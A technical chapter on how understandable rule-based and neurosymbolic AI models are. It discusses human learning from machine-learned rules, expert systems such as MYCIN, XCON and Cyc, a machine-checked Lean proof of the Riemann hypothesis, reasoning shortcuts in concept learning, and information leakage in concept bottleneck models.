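In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Their program used inductive logic programming to learn a strategy from example circuits, which was to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven yields about 0.54 bits.

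Language models turned the learned program into explanations in ordinary English, and experts wrote shorter ones. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples with simple feedback, 62 also received the machine-written explanations and 42 the expert-written ones. All three groups then had to choose the best first test in new circuits, in systems of water pipes and in a search for a number in an ordered list.

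The preregistered main analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks. The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. Among them, those who had read the expert-written explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuits than those who had only studied examples, a large effect. The machine-written explanations still made no difference, although language models had rated their quality highly. Subgroup results like these are less reliable than the preregistered test, but they suggest that brevity helps and that a language model's rating of an explanation is a poor guide to whether people will learn from it.

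People have learned successfully from machine-learned rules in other experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. It reports that participants could not reliably work out a relation from examples, but could apply a program's learned definition of it to new cases.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found both help and harm in one experiment. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands so that people would not recognise it. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. The rule for winning in two, for example, is to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty, so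 an opponent who faces two pairs can block only one.

The main analysis included only people with middling scores at the start. It compared 29 who saw explanations based on these rules with 29 who did not.

| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Can win in one move | no clear effect |
| Can win in two moves | better choices than without explanations |
| Can win in three moves | worse choices than before the explanations |

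Ai and colleagues propose that a set of rules helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because the player can look for the winning square. The rule for winning in two moves saves effort because the player counts pairs instead of searching through the opponent's possible replies.

The strategy for winning in three moves seems to have been too long. To explain why length matters so much, the researchers treat a learner as someone searching through all the programs that could be the right one. If each rule follows one of m patterns, has at most j conditions and uses p basic relations, the number of possible programs with n rules is

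(m × p<sup>1+j</sup>)<sup>n</sup>

In the game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so every extra rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Two rules allow 1,024 programs, four allow about a million, and the seven rules for winning in three moves allow about 34 billion.

The researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that people recruited online could manage two such rules and university students four. These limits come from the same experiment that the theory was meant to explain, so other experiments would have to confirm them. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute to people's familiarity with the game and the complexity of the explanations.

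Teaching in stages may raise the limit. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without programming experience to sort objects. People did better when they learned to merge two sorted groups before learning to sort than when they learned in the reverse order, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Machine-learned explanations helped them improve their methods further.

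### A long list or a small network?

Lipton argues that a compact network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. For anyone working through a whole model by hand, size may therefore matter more than whether the model consists of rules or weights.

None of these experiments compared a long rule list with a small neural network. However, the apartment model was very close to a small network, since it computed a weighted sum, as a single network unit does before any threshold. People could predict its output fairly well with two weights but badly with eight. They also took longer to use rule sets as the sets grew. Both results fit Lipton's argument, and the apartment experiment suggests that a network would have to be very small for anyone to follow it in their head.

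Factors other than length also affect how well people understand a model. Lakkaraju's decision set and decision list had almost the same number of rules, yet students described the set correctly 81% of the time and the list 17%. Lage and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which people found larger models easier to understand, and one in which more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of a recommendation system. A very short model can leave out something the reader expects.

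The argument also depends on what the reader wants to know. If the question is why the hospital program raised the alert about Ana, the reader only has to follow a short chain of rules, however many rules the program holds. A model with 100,000 weights may have no such short chain, because every weight can affect the answer.

Someone who wants to know what the program will do for the next thousand patients has to consider the whole set of rules. Lage's results suggest a pace of about one second per line, so reading 100,000 rules once would take about 28 hours, and nobody could remember them all at the end. Lipton is right about reading the whole model, but rules still have an advantage when a person wants to check one decision.

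### The reasons that MYCIN left out

When MYCIN asked a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that depended on this rule's conclusion, and so on, back towards the original question of which organisms were causing the infection and how to treat them. HOW worked in the other direction and listed the rules behind a conclusion. MYCIN could do this because it reasoned by backward chaining, so every question it asked belonged to a chain of goals.

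William Clancey, a computer scientist at Stanford, found that these explanations lacked the reasons behind the rules when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) gives the example of a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason because it could make the right recommendation without it.

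A student who knows only the rule can apply it but can't tell when to break it. If tetracycline were the only drug that could save a child's life, it would be worth giving even if it discoloured the child's teeth. Typing WHY again would not help the student see this, because MYCIN could only display more rules of the same kind.

Clancey also found knowledge hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One MYCIN rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but this order kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule did not include that reason.

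MYCIN's explanations were faithful, but they omitted the medical knowledge that had led experts to write the rules. Its developers could have added that knowledge, but they would have had to write down much more than the diagnoses required.

### When the rules run to thousands

XCON, originally called R1, showed that a large set of rules is hard to maintain even when each rule is readable. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it in 1980. The program checked customers' orders, added missing parts and worked out how the parts should fit together.

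Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital estimated in *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (1989) that XCON and related systems saved the company more than $40 million a year. But Digital kept introducing new products, and each one could require new rules or changes to old ones. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, of which about half changed every year. That is around a dozen rules per working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change.

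The difficulty came from how the rules affected one another. XCON used forward chaining, so applying a rule changed the stored facts, which could trigger or block other rules. When several rules matched at once, the program chose between them using general principles, such as preferring a more specific rule. A developer therefore could not tell when a rule would take effect by reading that rule alone. The number of pairs that might interact also rises steeply with the number of rules, from 66 pairs for 12 rules to about 19 million for 6,200.

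Digital rebuilt XCON using a method called RIME, which required developers to state what part of the task each rule belonged to and how the program should choose between competing rules. This made explicit some of the control knowledge that had been scattered through the old version, but developers still had to keep thousands of rules up to date.

Cyc was a much larger attempt to write knowledge down by hand. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense, which meant encoding things so obvious that people rarely say them, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), it produced about 30 million assertions over four decades and took about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Reading every assertion, at ten seconds each, would take a person about 83,000 hours.

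People can use Cyc without reading all of it. Its developers divided the knowledge into contexts that only have to be consistent internally, so vampires can exist in a context about fiction but not in one about biology. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus argue that Cyc has an important advantage over language models because it can give step-by-step arguments for its answers. They also explain that Cyc came to rely on more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs because general methods of inference were too slow.

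Cyc had some practical uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to help medical researchers turn their questions into searches of patient records. But Lenat had hoped that it would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn most new things by reading, and it never did. Liu judges the project a failure by its original aim. Cyc is good evidence that people can keep adding readable statements for decades and still get traceable answers, though it provides little evidence that hand-written knowledge alone can cover common sense.

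### A proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or more than 23 years of full-time work.

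Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true, because Lean's kernel, a small central program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier results by fixed logical rules. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several independent checks had succeeded, and certified the proof as correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and the proof of a more general version for functions known as Dirichlet L-functions.

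A person still needs to read the statement being proved, because a checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, for example if someone had defined a key function incorrectly. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how mathematicians had already added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, only a few lines long, to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In words, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A reader also has to check the definitions behind these terms, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

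Even mathematics written by AI is not always checked by machine. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Readers have to find any mistakes in the rest themselves.

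A correct proof can still leave mathematicians without the understanding they wanted. In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians want to know which ideas make a theorem true and where else those ideas might work. They can know that each of 17 million steps is valid without learning this, just as students could know MYCIN's rule about tetracycline without knowing why it existed.

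Length is part of the obstacle, and in this case it shrank quickly. On November 25 a 76,000-line version appeared, less than half of one per cent as long as the original, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 211 hours, or a little over five working weeks. Although both versions pass the checker, the shorter one is a much better place to start for a mathematician looking for the main ideas. Understanding why a line of Lean is there, however, may take longer than the ten seconds allowed for reading it.

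This success applies only partly to rule-based models. In mathematics, the millions of other lines follow from a few axioms and from definitions that specialists can inspect. In the hospital program, however, each of the 100,000 rules is an assumption about medicine. A checker could confirm that the alert about Ana follows from those rules, but it could not detect that one of them is out of date, so doctors would still have to read the rules and keep them correct.

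## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

Even a short, correct rule gives a misleading explanation if its input concepts have the wrong names. If engineers train the driving model only on final decisions, nothing in the training ensures that its network's "red light" value represents red lights.

A reasoning shortcut is a way of getting right final answers, in line with the rules, from concepts that carry the wrong meaning.

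### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

Suppose the network switches on "red light" whenever it sees a red light or a pedestrian, and never switches on "pedestrian". The car still makes the right decision in all four situations, so training does not correct the network. Marconato and colleagues then imagine engineers reusing the network in an ambulance, which has to stop only for people during an emergency.

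| On the road | Concept that is on | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | go | go |
| red light | red light | stop | go |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | go (wrong) |
| both | red light | stop | go (wrong) |

The new rule is correct and the program applies it correctly, but the ambulance drives toward the pedestrian. The only earlier sign of the problem was the false "red light" in the ordinary car's explanations.

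Shortcuts are harmless to someone who only wants correct decisions under the original rule on the same kind of images, but they matter to anyone who reads the explanations, reuses the concepts or tries to prove that the car is safe. An engineer could formally prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on, but if "pedestrian" never comes on, the proof doesn't show that the car will stop for a person.

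A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never predicting that its condition holds. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier trained without labelled 6s. Its only guidance about 6s is the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, in which case it learns nothing about 6s.

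In 1976 the American AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of a similar illusion in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and then credited the programs with whatever the names suggested. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" and proposed replacing them with a meaningless label such as G0034, to see whether anyone would still be convinced. The stop rule then becomes

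(G0033 ∨ G0034) ⇔ stop

Training on decisions enforces only that at least one of the two values is on exactly when the car should stop. Gradient descent never uses the words "pedestrian" and "red light". McDermott was criticising people who misjudged code they could read. The meaning of a neural concept is harder to check, because someone has to compare its values with the images.

### Counting the wrong readings

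Let g be the true situation on the road, and let α(g) be the concept values that the network gives for it. The rule β turns concept values into a decision. A remapping α is a shortcut if it differs from the intended one and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data

In words, the rule gives the same decision for the network's values as for the true ones.

Under the stop rule, an empty road must keep its true values, since no other values lead to "go". Each of the other three situations can take the values of any of the three, because they all lead to "stop". So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings preserve every decision, but only one is intended. If engineers add "cyclist" as a third reason to stop, seven situations lead to "stop", and the number of remappings rises to 7<sup>7</sup>, or 823,543.

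Marconato and colleagues also reduce the digit addition task to two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. One network reads each image separately, so it must assign a value to each of the four digits. Ten ordered pairs add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings give the correct sums. One incorrect reading takes 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, which still gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

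Four things determine how many shortcuts a task has:

- **The knowledge.** A rule that gave each of the four road situations its own answer would leave only the intended reading. The stop rule gives three of them the same answer.
- **The data.** Each new combination of concepts in the training examples is another condition that a wrong reading has to meet.
- **The loss**, which is the error that training minimises. Engineers can add a penalty that makes some wrong readings costly, for example by requiring a second network to redraw the image from the concept values.
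- **The model family.** If one network saw only the traffic lights and another only the road, neither could confuse the two, and the 27 remappings would shrink to one.

Small additions to the two sums show how much each kind of information is worth.

| Added to the two sums | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| nothing | 60 |
| different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| whether the first digit is larger than the second | 15 |
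| one image with the label 4 | 6 |
| the product of the two digits | 4 |
| the product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 3 and 2. So for these two examples, Marconato and colleagues are not quite right to state that the products alone leave only the intended reading.

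A program that learns the rules as well as the concepts has even more freedom. The network could use "pedestrian" to mean that the road is clear, and the rule learner could produce the rule "if not pedestrian, stop". An engineer could prevent this particular mistake by labelling the concepts, but Marconato and colleagues report that even accurate concepts do not guarantee that the program learns the intended rules.

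### What more data can settle

More examples of the same kind can't distinguish between readings of the symbols that fit both the rules and the labels. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that when several readings remain, a sufficiently flexible network can get every answer right while its concept error has no upper limit.

Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) prove a more encouraging theorem. If the count of shortcuts for a task is zero, any network that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts. The theorem assumes that each image determines its true concept values and that those values determine the label. It also requires an inference layer that becomes less certain when the network mixes two sets of concept values that lead to different labels. Probabilistic methods such as DeepProbLog meet this last requirement, but not every fuzzy method does.

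Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) found a simple test for tasks in which the same network reads several inputs separately. A rule passes if setting every input to the same value gives a different answer for each value. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums. A rule that outputs whether two bits differ fails because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. Under that rule, a network that read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would always give the right answer.

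When a rule passes, low error on the answers guarantees low error on the concepts, but the guarantee is loose. For two digits, the concept error can be as large as a constant times the square root of the answer error. If that constant were 1, a network that got 1% of the sums wrong could still misread 10% of the digits.

DeepProbLog could learn to read digits from their sums because one network read each image separately and the examples covered enough combinations. We can infer little from its success about rules like the stop rule.

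Engineers can check a task for shortcuts before they train a network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the check as a problem for a solver. In their first example, a network must assign the values 0 to 3 to four digits, using each value once. The only other constraints are that the first and last values add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3, which leaves eight possible assignments.

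A quick test for shortcuts is to look for two values that can be swapped without breaking a constraint. Finding such a pair proves that a shortcut exists, but finding none doesn't rule out shortcuts that rotate three or more values. Takemura and colleagues prove that a full check is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like the weighted model counting that DeepProbLog relies on. The program by Takemura and colleagues always gives the correct answer if it has time to finish. Another tool, countrss, estimates the number of shortcuts, but it assumes that the network processes each object separately.

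### Measured gaps between answers and concepts

Researchers can measure shortcuts only if they know the true concept values. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues published rsbench, a collection of tasks that includes these values. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) compares several training methods on rsbench and related tasks.

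One task is to choose between stopping and driving on, using six concepts from the BDD-OIA dashcam images. Another is to apply the formula "a and b, or not d" to images of three bits. The other two are digit sums, one with all combinations of digits and one with only four combinations of the digits 0 to 4.

The table compares a model trained only on answers, one that also had soft background rules, and one trained with full concept labels. The concept score is F1, which combines the share of a concept's detections that are correct with the share of its real occurrences that the network finds. A perfect score is 1.

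| Task | Answers right, all three models | Concept score, answers only | With soft rules | With concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 77% | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Three-bit formula | 100% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Digit sums | about 99% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Digit sums, four combinations | 100% | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Nobody could tell the three models apart by their answers. The first model answered about 99% of the full digit sums correctly, but its concept score was only 0.21. This does not contradict the guarantee for addition, because here a single network produced the values for both positions and could swap the left and right digits without changing the sum.

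Concept quality also depends partly on chance. Over ten training runs on the three-bit formula, concept scores averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.23, although the answers were almost always right. An engineer who trained the model once could get good or bad concepts and would see no difference in accuracy.

In the driving task, the model scored only 0.46 even with full concept labels, so shortcuts explain at most part of why it learned the concepts poorly. Some of the six concepts may be hard to recognise from the image features the researchers used.

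*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in models that check 4-by-4 Sudoku grids of handwritten digits. An earlier method, trained only on whether each grid was valid, judged 76% of the grids and read 32% of the digits correctly. Random guessing would get about half of the grids and a quarter of the digits right.

In another test, the training pairs had two even digits or two odd digits, while the test pairs had one even and one odd digit. The same earlier method read 27% of the digits correctly and got 5% of the sums right. As in the ambulance problem, concepts that seemed good enough in training failed when the combinations changed.

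### Possible shortcuts and actual ones

A large number of possible shortcuts does not mean that trained models will take many of them, and some ways of analysing the possibilities can mislead. Takemura and colleagues suggested grouping the possible readings by symmetry. If a renaming of the values turns every valid reading into another valid reading, two readings that differ only by that renaming are the same mistake. Readings that no such renaming connects are different mistakes, which is more worrying.

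Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that this definition requires all concepts to share one list of values, which they don't in realistic tasks. For example, pictures in the rsbench task CLE4EVR show two objects, each with one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. The most direct fix is to pad the shorter lists with dummy values until all have the same length, but a renaming then treats the second colour and the second shape as the same value just because both come second in their lists.

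With padding, symmetry failed to explain 90.91% of the pairs of valid readings. When Xu allowed each attribute its own renaming, symmetry explained every pair. Reordering the attributes in the configuration file also changed which values the padded analysis treated as interchangeable. The number of valid readings stayed the same throughout, so the symmetry test was at fault.

Xu then examined ten training runs on each of rsbench's arithmetic tasks and found 94 cases in which a model misread digits but still got the right answer. In all 94, the answer was a product equal to 0. A product is 0 whenever one factor is 0, so a model can misread the other factor without penalty. The analysis had also flagged twelve other answers as open to shortcuts, but no model took a shortcut on any of them. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as 0 had, the errors moved to 7.

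Roughly two-thirds of these cases may be ordinary misreadings that happened to occur where the rule could not detect them. Given how often each model misread digits, independent errors alone would have produced about 6.2 such cases per run, and Xu observed 9.4. The location of the errors is still useful to an engineer because it shows which part of a rule gives the network the least guidance.

### Remedies and their costs

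Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies for shortcuts. Several removed all shortcuts from digit or shape tasks, but on the BDD-OIA driving images, four failed to do so and nobody had tested the other six.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If people marked every pedestrian in the training images, the number of remappings of the stop rule would fall from 27 to 4, and "pedestrian" would be right in all 4. But labels are expensive. A flexible network might also learn the labelled combinations of concepts but misread the others, and the 20 yes-or-no concepts in the full driving task have more than a million combinations.

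Training on several tasks at once needs no concept labels, but it needs final answers for every task. Suppose the same network serves both the ordinary car and the ambulance, which in an emergency stops only for people. As before, only 4 of the 27 remappings survive, and "pedestrian" is always right. The network may still fail to detect a red light when there is also a pedestrian. The hard part is finding a second task that separates the right concepts. In the digit example, asking which digit is larger left 15 readings, while asking for the product left 4.

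#### One labelled example per concept

Labelling a single image of each concept takes less work. In the method of Galván-López and colleagues, a program keeps a list of concept combinations that would give the correct answer. It favours the combinations in which each image resembles the labelled example of its concept, and trains the network towards them. With one labelled image per digit, accuracy rose from 32% to 99% on the Sudoku digits and from 76% to 90% on the grids. On the mixed pairs of even and odd digits, the network read 96% of the digits correctly.

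An older method that also uses one labelled image per concept did equally well on Sudoku but took twice as long to train. Galván-López and colleagues credit the labelled images above all, but their results are less clear. The network still read 90% of the Sudoku digits correctly without the images, but only 73% when the program kept one combination instead of several. The method also needs each concept to look similar across images. One picture of a pedestrian is a poorer guide to people seen at night, from behind or half hidden by a van than one picture of a 3 is to other 3s.

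#### Soft background rules

Engineers can also write down general knowledge about the concepts, such as "a light is not red and green at once". Song and Hoehndorf make such rules soft. A reading that breaks a rule keeps only a fraction of its weight,

e<sup>−βλ</sup>

where λ is the importance of that rule and β sets the strength of all of them. If βλ = 2, the reading keeps about 14% of its weight. A hard rule would remove the reading altogether, so one mistaken rule could rule out the truth.

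This helped most on the full digit sums, where the concept score rose from 0.21 to 0.50. Nearly all of the gain came from one rule about the order of the two digits, and without it the score was 0.26. On the three-bit formula, the soft rules made no difference, but enforcing the same rules strictly lowered the score to 0.52. Background knowledge therefore helps only if it distinguishes between readings of the symbols that fit the task equally well. It can also make the results worse. When Song and Hoehndorf deliberately added a rule that favoured a shortcut, the model moved towards it.

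Takemura and Inoue change the link between the network and the rules instead. Each output of their network stands for exactly one logical statement, so when a rule is broken, the method directly corrects the output responsible. They report fewer shortcuts on handwritten digits than with fuzzy or probabilistic methods.

#### Models that express doubt

If no practical remedy removes the ambiguity, a model can still indicate which of its concepts are uncertain, but ordinary training discourages this. Suppose a network is shown a lone pedestrian and has no basis for choosing between "pedestrian" and "red light", either of which means "stop". It should give each a probability of 0.5. But if the model treats the two concepts as independent, this implies a 0.25 chance that neither is present. The probability of "stop" is then only 0.75, which training penalises, whereas choosing either concept with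 certainty would give a probability of 1.

An ensemble avoids this problem. In the BEARS method, engineers train several concept extractors with a penalty that pushes them towards different readings. One may label the pedestrian a red light and another a pedestrian, each with certainty. Averaging them gives each label a probability of one half, and every member still outputs "stop". If all the members agree on a concept such as "green light", its average probability stays high. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten members are enough in practice, and that people can then focus their labelling on the uncertain concepts.

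Song and Hoehndorf tested an ensemble of three models. On the driving task, the average gap between its confidence in a concept and its accuracy was 0.18, compared with 0.33 for a single model trained only on answers. On the three-bit formula, the ensemble increased the gap from 0.11 to 0.18. It did not much improve the concepts themselves on any task.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) gets a similar effect from one model by averaging its output over the renamings that leave the rule unchanged. In the earlier driving example, the network gave a probability of 0.72 to a red light alone, 0.02 to a pedestrian alone and 0.18 to both. Swapping the two names and averaging gives 0.37 to each alone and leaves 0.18 for both. "Red light" and "pedestrian" then each have a probability of 0.55, instead of 0.9 and 0.2, while the probability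 of "stop" stays at 0.92. On handwritten digits, averaging gave more realistic confidence than an ensemble did. The calculation is exact only if the data do not distinguish the two names.

This kind of uncertainty makes an explanation more honest but less informative. A passenger would learn that the car stopped for either a pedestrian or a red light, and that the model could not determine which.

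### Can pretrained models supply the concepts?

Many researchers now take concept values from a large pretrained model instead of training a new network on final decisions. A model trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures has already had to connect the word "pedestrian" with people on the road. It learned this connection without the stop rule, so the rule's ambiguity cannot corrupt it. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to work partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks. They mention a 2019 game-playing system that avoided shortcuts with the help of pretrained shape detectors.

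Pretraining has to supply the named concepts themselves, though, not just useful features. The driving models of Song and Hoehndorf started from ready-made image features that stayed fixed throughout training, but those trained without concept labels still had concept scores of only 0.28 to 0.36. With such features, the final decisions still determine which inputs the network labels "red light".

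Even then, the ambiguity can return if engineers adjust the pretrained model using final decisions alone. Its "red light" symbol can gradually start responding to pedestrians without making any decision worse. Engineers can prevent this by leaving the concept model unchanged, or by continuing to check it against concept labels during training.

Pretrained models also make ordinary mistakes. Debole and colleagues (2025) and Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models misjudged some basic visual concepts. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are a poor guide to current error rates. Stein and colleagues (2025) found a problem closer to a shortcut. When language models had to come up with both the concepts and a program for a task, they sometimes produced badly grounded concepts that still led to the right answers.

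Using a pretrained model therefore replaces most of the shortcut problem with a more familiar one, recognition errors. Engineers can measure those errors by labelling a few hundred images and comparing the labels with the model's values. The sample should include many images of pedestrians with a green light, and many of red lights with no pedestrians, because a model that confuses pedestrians with red lights will still be correct on images that contain both.

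## Do predictions really pass through the named concepts?

Training the concept extractor directly on labels for every concept in the training images removes most reasoning shortcuts. But even accurate concept values can carry extra information, and some models can reach a decision without using the values a person reads. Researchers have studied both problems mainly in concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then use them to predict the final label.

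### Two functions and a bottleneck

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. The concept extractor, g, turns an image x into a list of scores ĉ, one for each concept, such as 0.9 for "curved beak". The label predictor, f, turns those scores into a label ŷ, such as a bird species:

x → g → ĉ → f → ŷ

In the driving example, engineers wrote the rule for getting from concepts to the decision. Here a training program learns the label predictor, f, from examples, so nobody has to know in advance how beaks and wings identify a species. The label predictor is often a simple weighted sum for each species, so a person can read how much each concept counts.

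Engineers can train the two functions in three ways:

- **Independent training** fits g to the images and their concept labels, and separately fits f to the true concept labels and the species. The label predictor receives g's scores only once the model is finished.
- **Sequential training** fits g first and then fits f to g's scores.
- **Joint training** fits both at once by minimising label error + λ × concept error, where engineers choose λ to set how much the concepts matter.

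The choice of training method affects what the scores mean. In joint training, the label error also changes g, so the scores can drift towards whatever helps to tell species apart. Sequential training prevents that drift, but f can still learn to use any pattern in g's scores. In independent training, f learns only from 0s and 1s, so it cannot pick up such patterns.

The main practical attraction of these models is intervention, in which a user corrects a concept score and the model updates its prediction. If the model gives "curved beak" a score of 0.9 but the user can see that the beak is straight, the user can set the score to 0 and f recomputes the species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes interventions as a test of whether a model uses its concepts as an expert would. If correct concept values don't improve the predictions,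 the model probably doesn't use its concepts that way.

### Embeddings and side channels

One score per concept leaves f with little information, so later designs give it more. A concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, v⁺ for the case that the concept is present and v⁻ for the case that it is absent. It then mixes them according to the concept's score p:

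p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

The label predictor f receives this mixture for each concept, which comes to 1,792 numbers for 112 concepts with 16 numbers in each list. A person reads only the 112 values of p. Setting p to 1 selects v⁺, but v⁺ comes from the image and can contain anything that helps identify the species.

A hybrid model keeps the ordinary scores and adds a side channel, a set of unnamed values that g also computes from the image. An intervention changes a concept score but not the side channel.

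### What leakage is

Leakage is information in a concept's value beyond the concept's named meaning. Suppose a collection of photographs contains equal numbers of curlews and whimbrels. Both birds have curved beaks, so the true value of "curved beak" is always 1 and doesn't help identify the species. Now suppose the concept extractor gives every curlew a score of 0.9 and every whimbrel 0.7. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no. But f can learn to answer "curlew" for scores above 0.8 and "whimbrel" for scores below it, and so identify every bird.

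Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Researchers use it to define two forms of leakage:

- task leakage: I(Ĉ<sub>i</sub>; Y) > I(C<sub>i</sub>; Y)
- leakage between concepts: I(Ĉ<sub>i</sub>; C<sub>j</sub>) > I(C<sub>i</sub>; C<sub>j</sub>)

Here C<sub>i</sub> is the true value of a concept, Ĉ<sub>i</sub> is the model's value for it, C<sub>j</sub> is a different concept and Y is the label. In the example, the true beak value gives 0 bits of information about the species, while the model's score gives 1 bit, enough to distinguish two equally likely species. The model's beak score also gives 1 bit about "striped crown", because whimbrels have striped crowns and curlews don't.

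The model's explanation for its answer would be a curved beak, but both birds have one, so it cannot be the reason for choosing between them. Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If a user correctly sets the curved-beak score to 1 for a whimbrel, the score rises above 0.8 and the prediction changes to "curlew".

### Building in relations between concepts

Engineers can try to prevent leakage by restricting what each concept affects. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) do this with a graph of relations. One of their tests uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. In their graph, "clothes" and "goods" exclude each other, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to the labels "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt".

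A program turns the graph into masks, which are tables of 0s and 1s. A 0 deletes a connection in the network, so "shoes" cannot affect the score for "T-shirt". Where concepts exclude each other, the program makes their scores add up to 1.

With only eight concepts, even a predictor given all their true values reaches 60% accuracy, because the concepts don't distinguish a shirt from a pullover when both are tops. Kalampalikis and colleagues count any accuracy above that level as leakage. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91%, and its accuracy fell to about 60% as they replaced its concept scores with the true values. They then tested which relations prevented this leakage.

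| Relations built in | Accuracy without exclusive groups | Accuracy with exclusive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts only | 90.3% | 67.6% |
| From concepts to labels only | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Both | 57.4% | 57.1% |

Restricting the links from concepts to labels removed all the surplus accuracy. This doesn't show that the scores contain no extra information, since they could carry a little while the model's other mistakes keep its accuracy below 60%.

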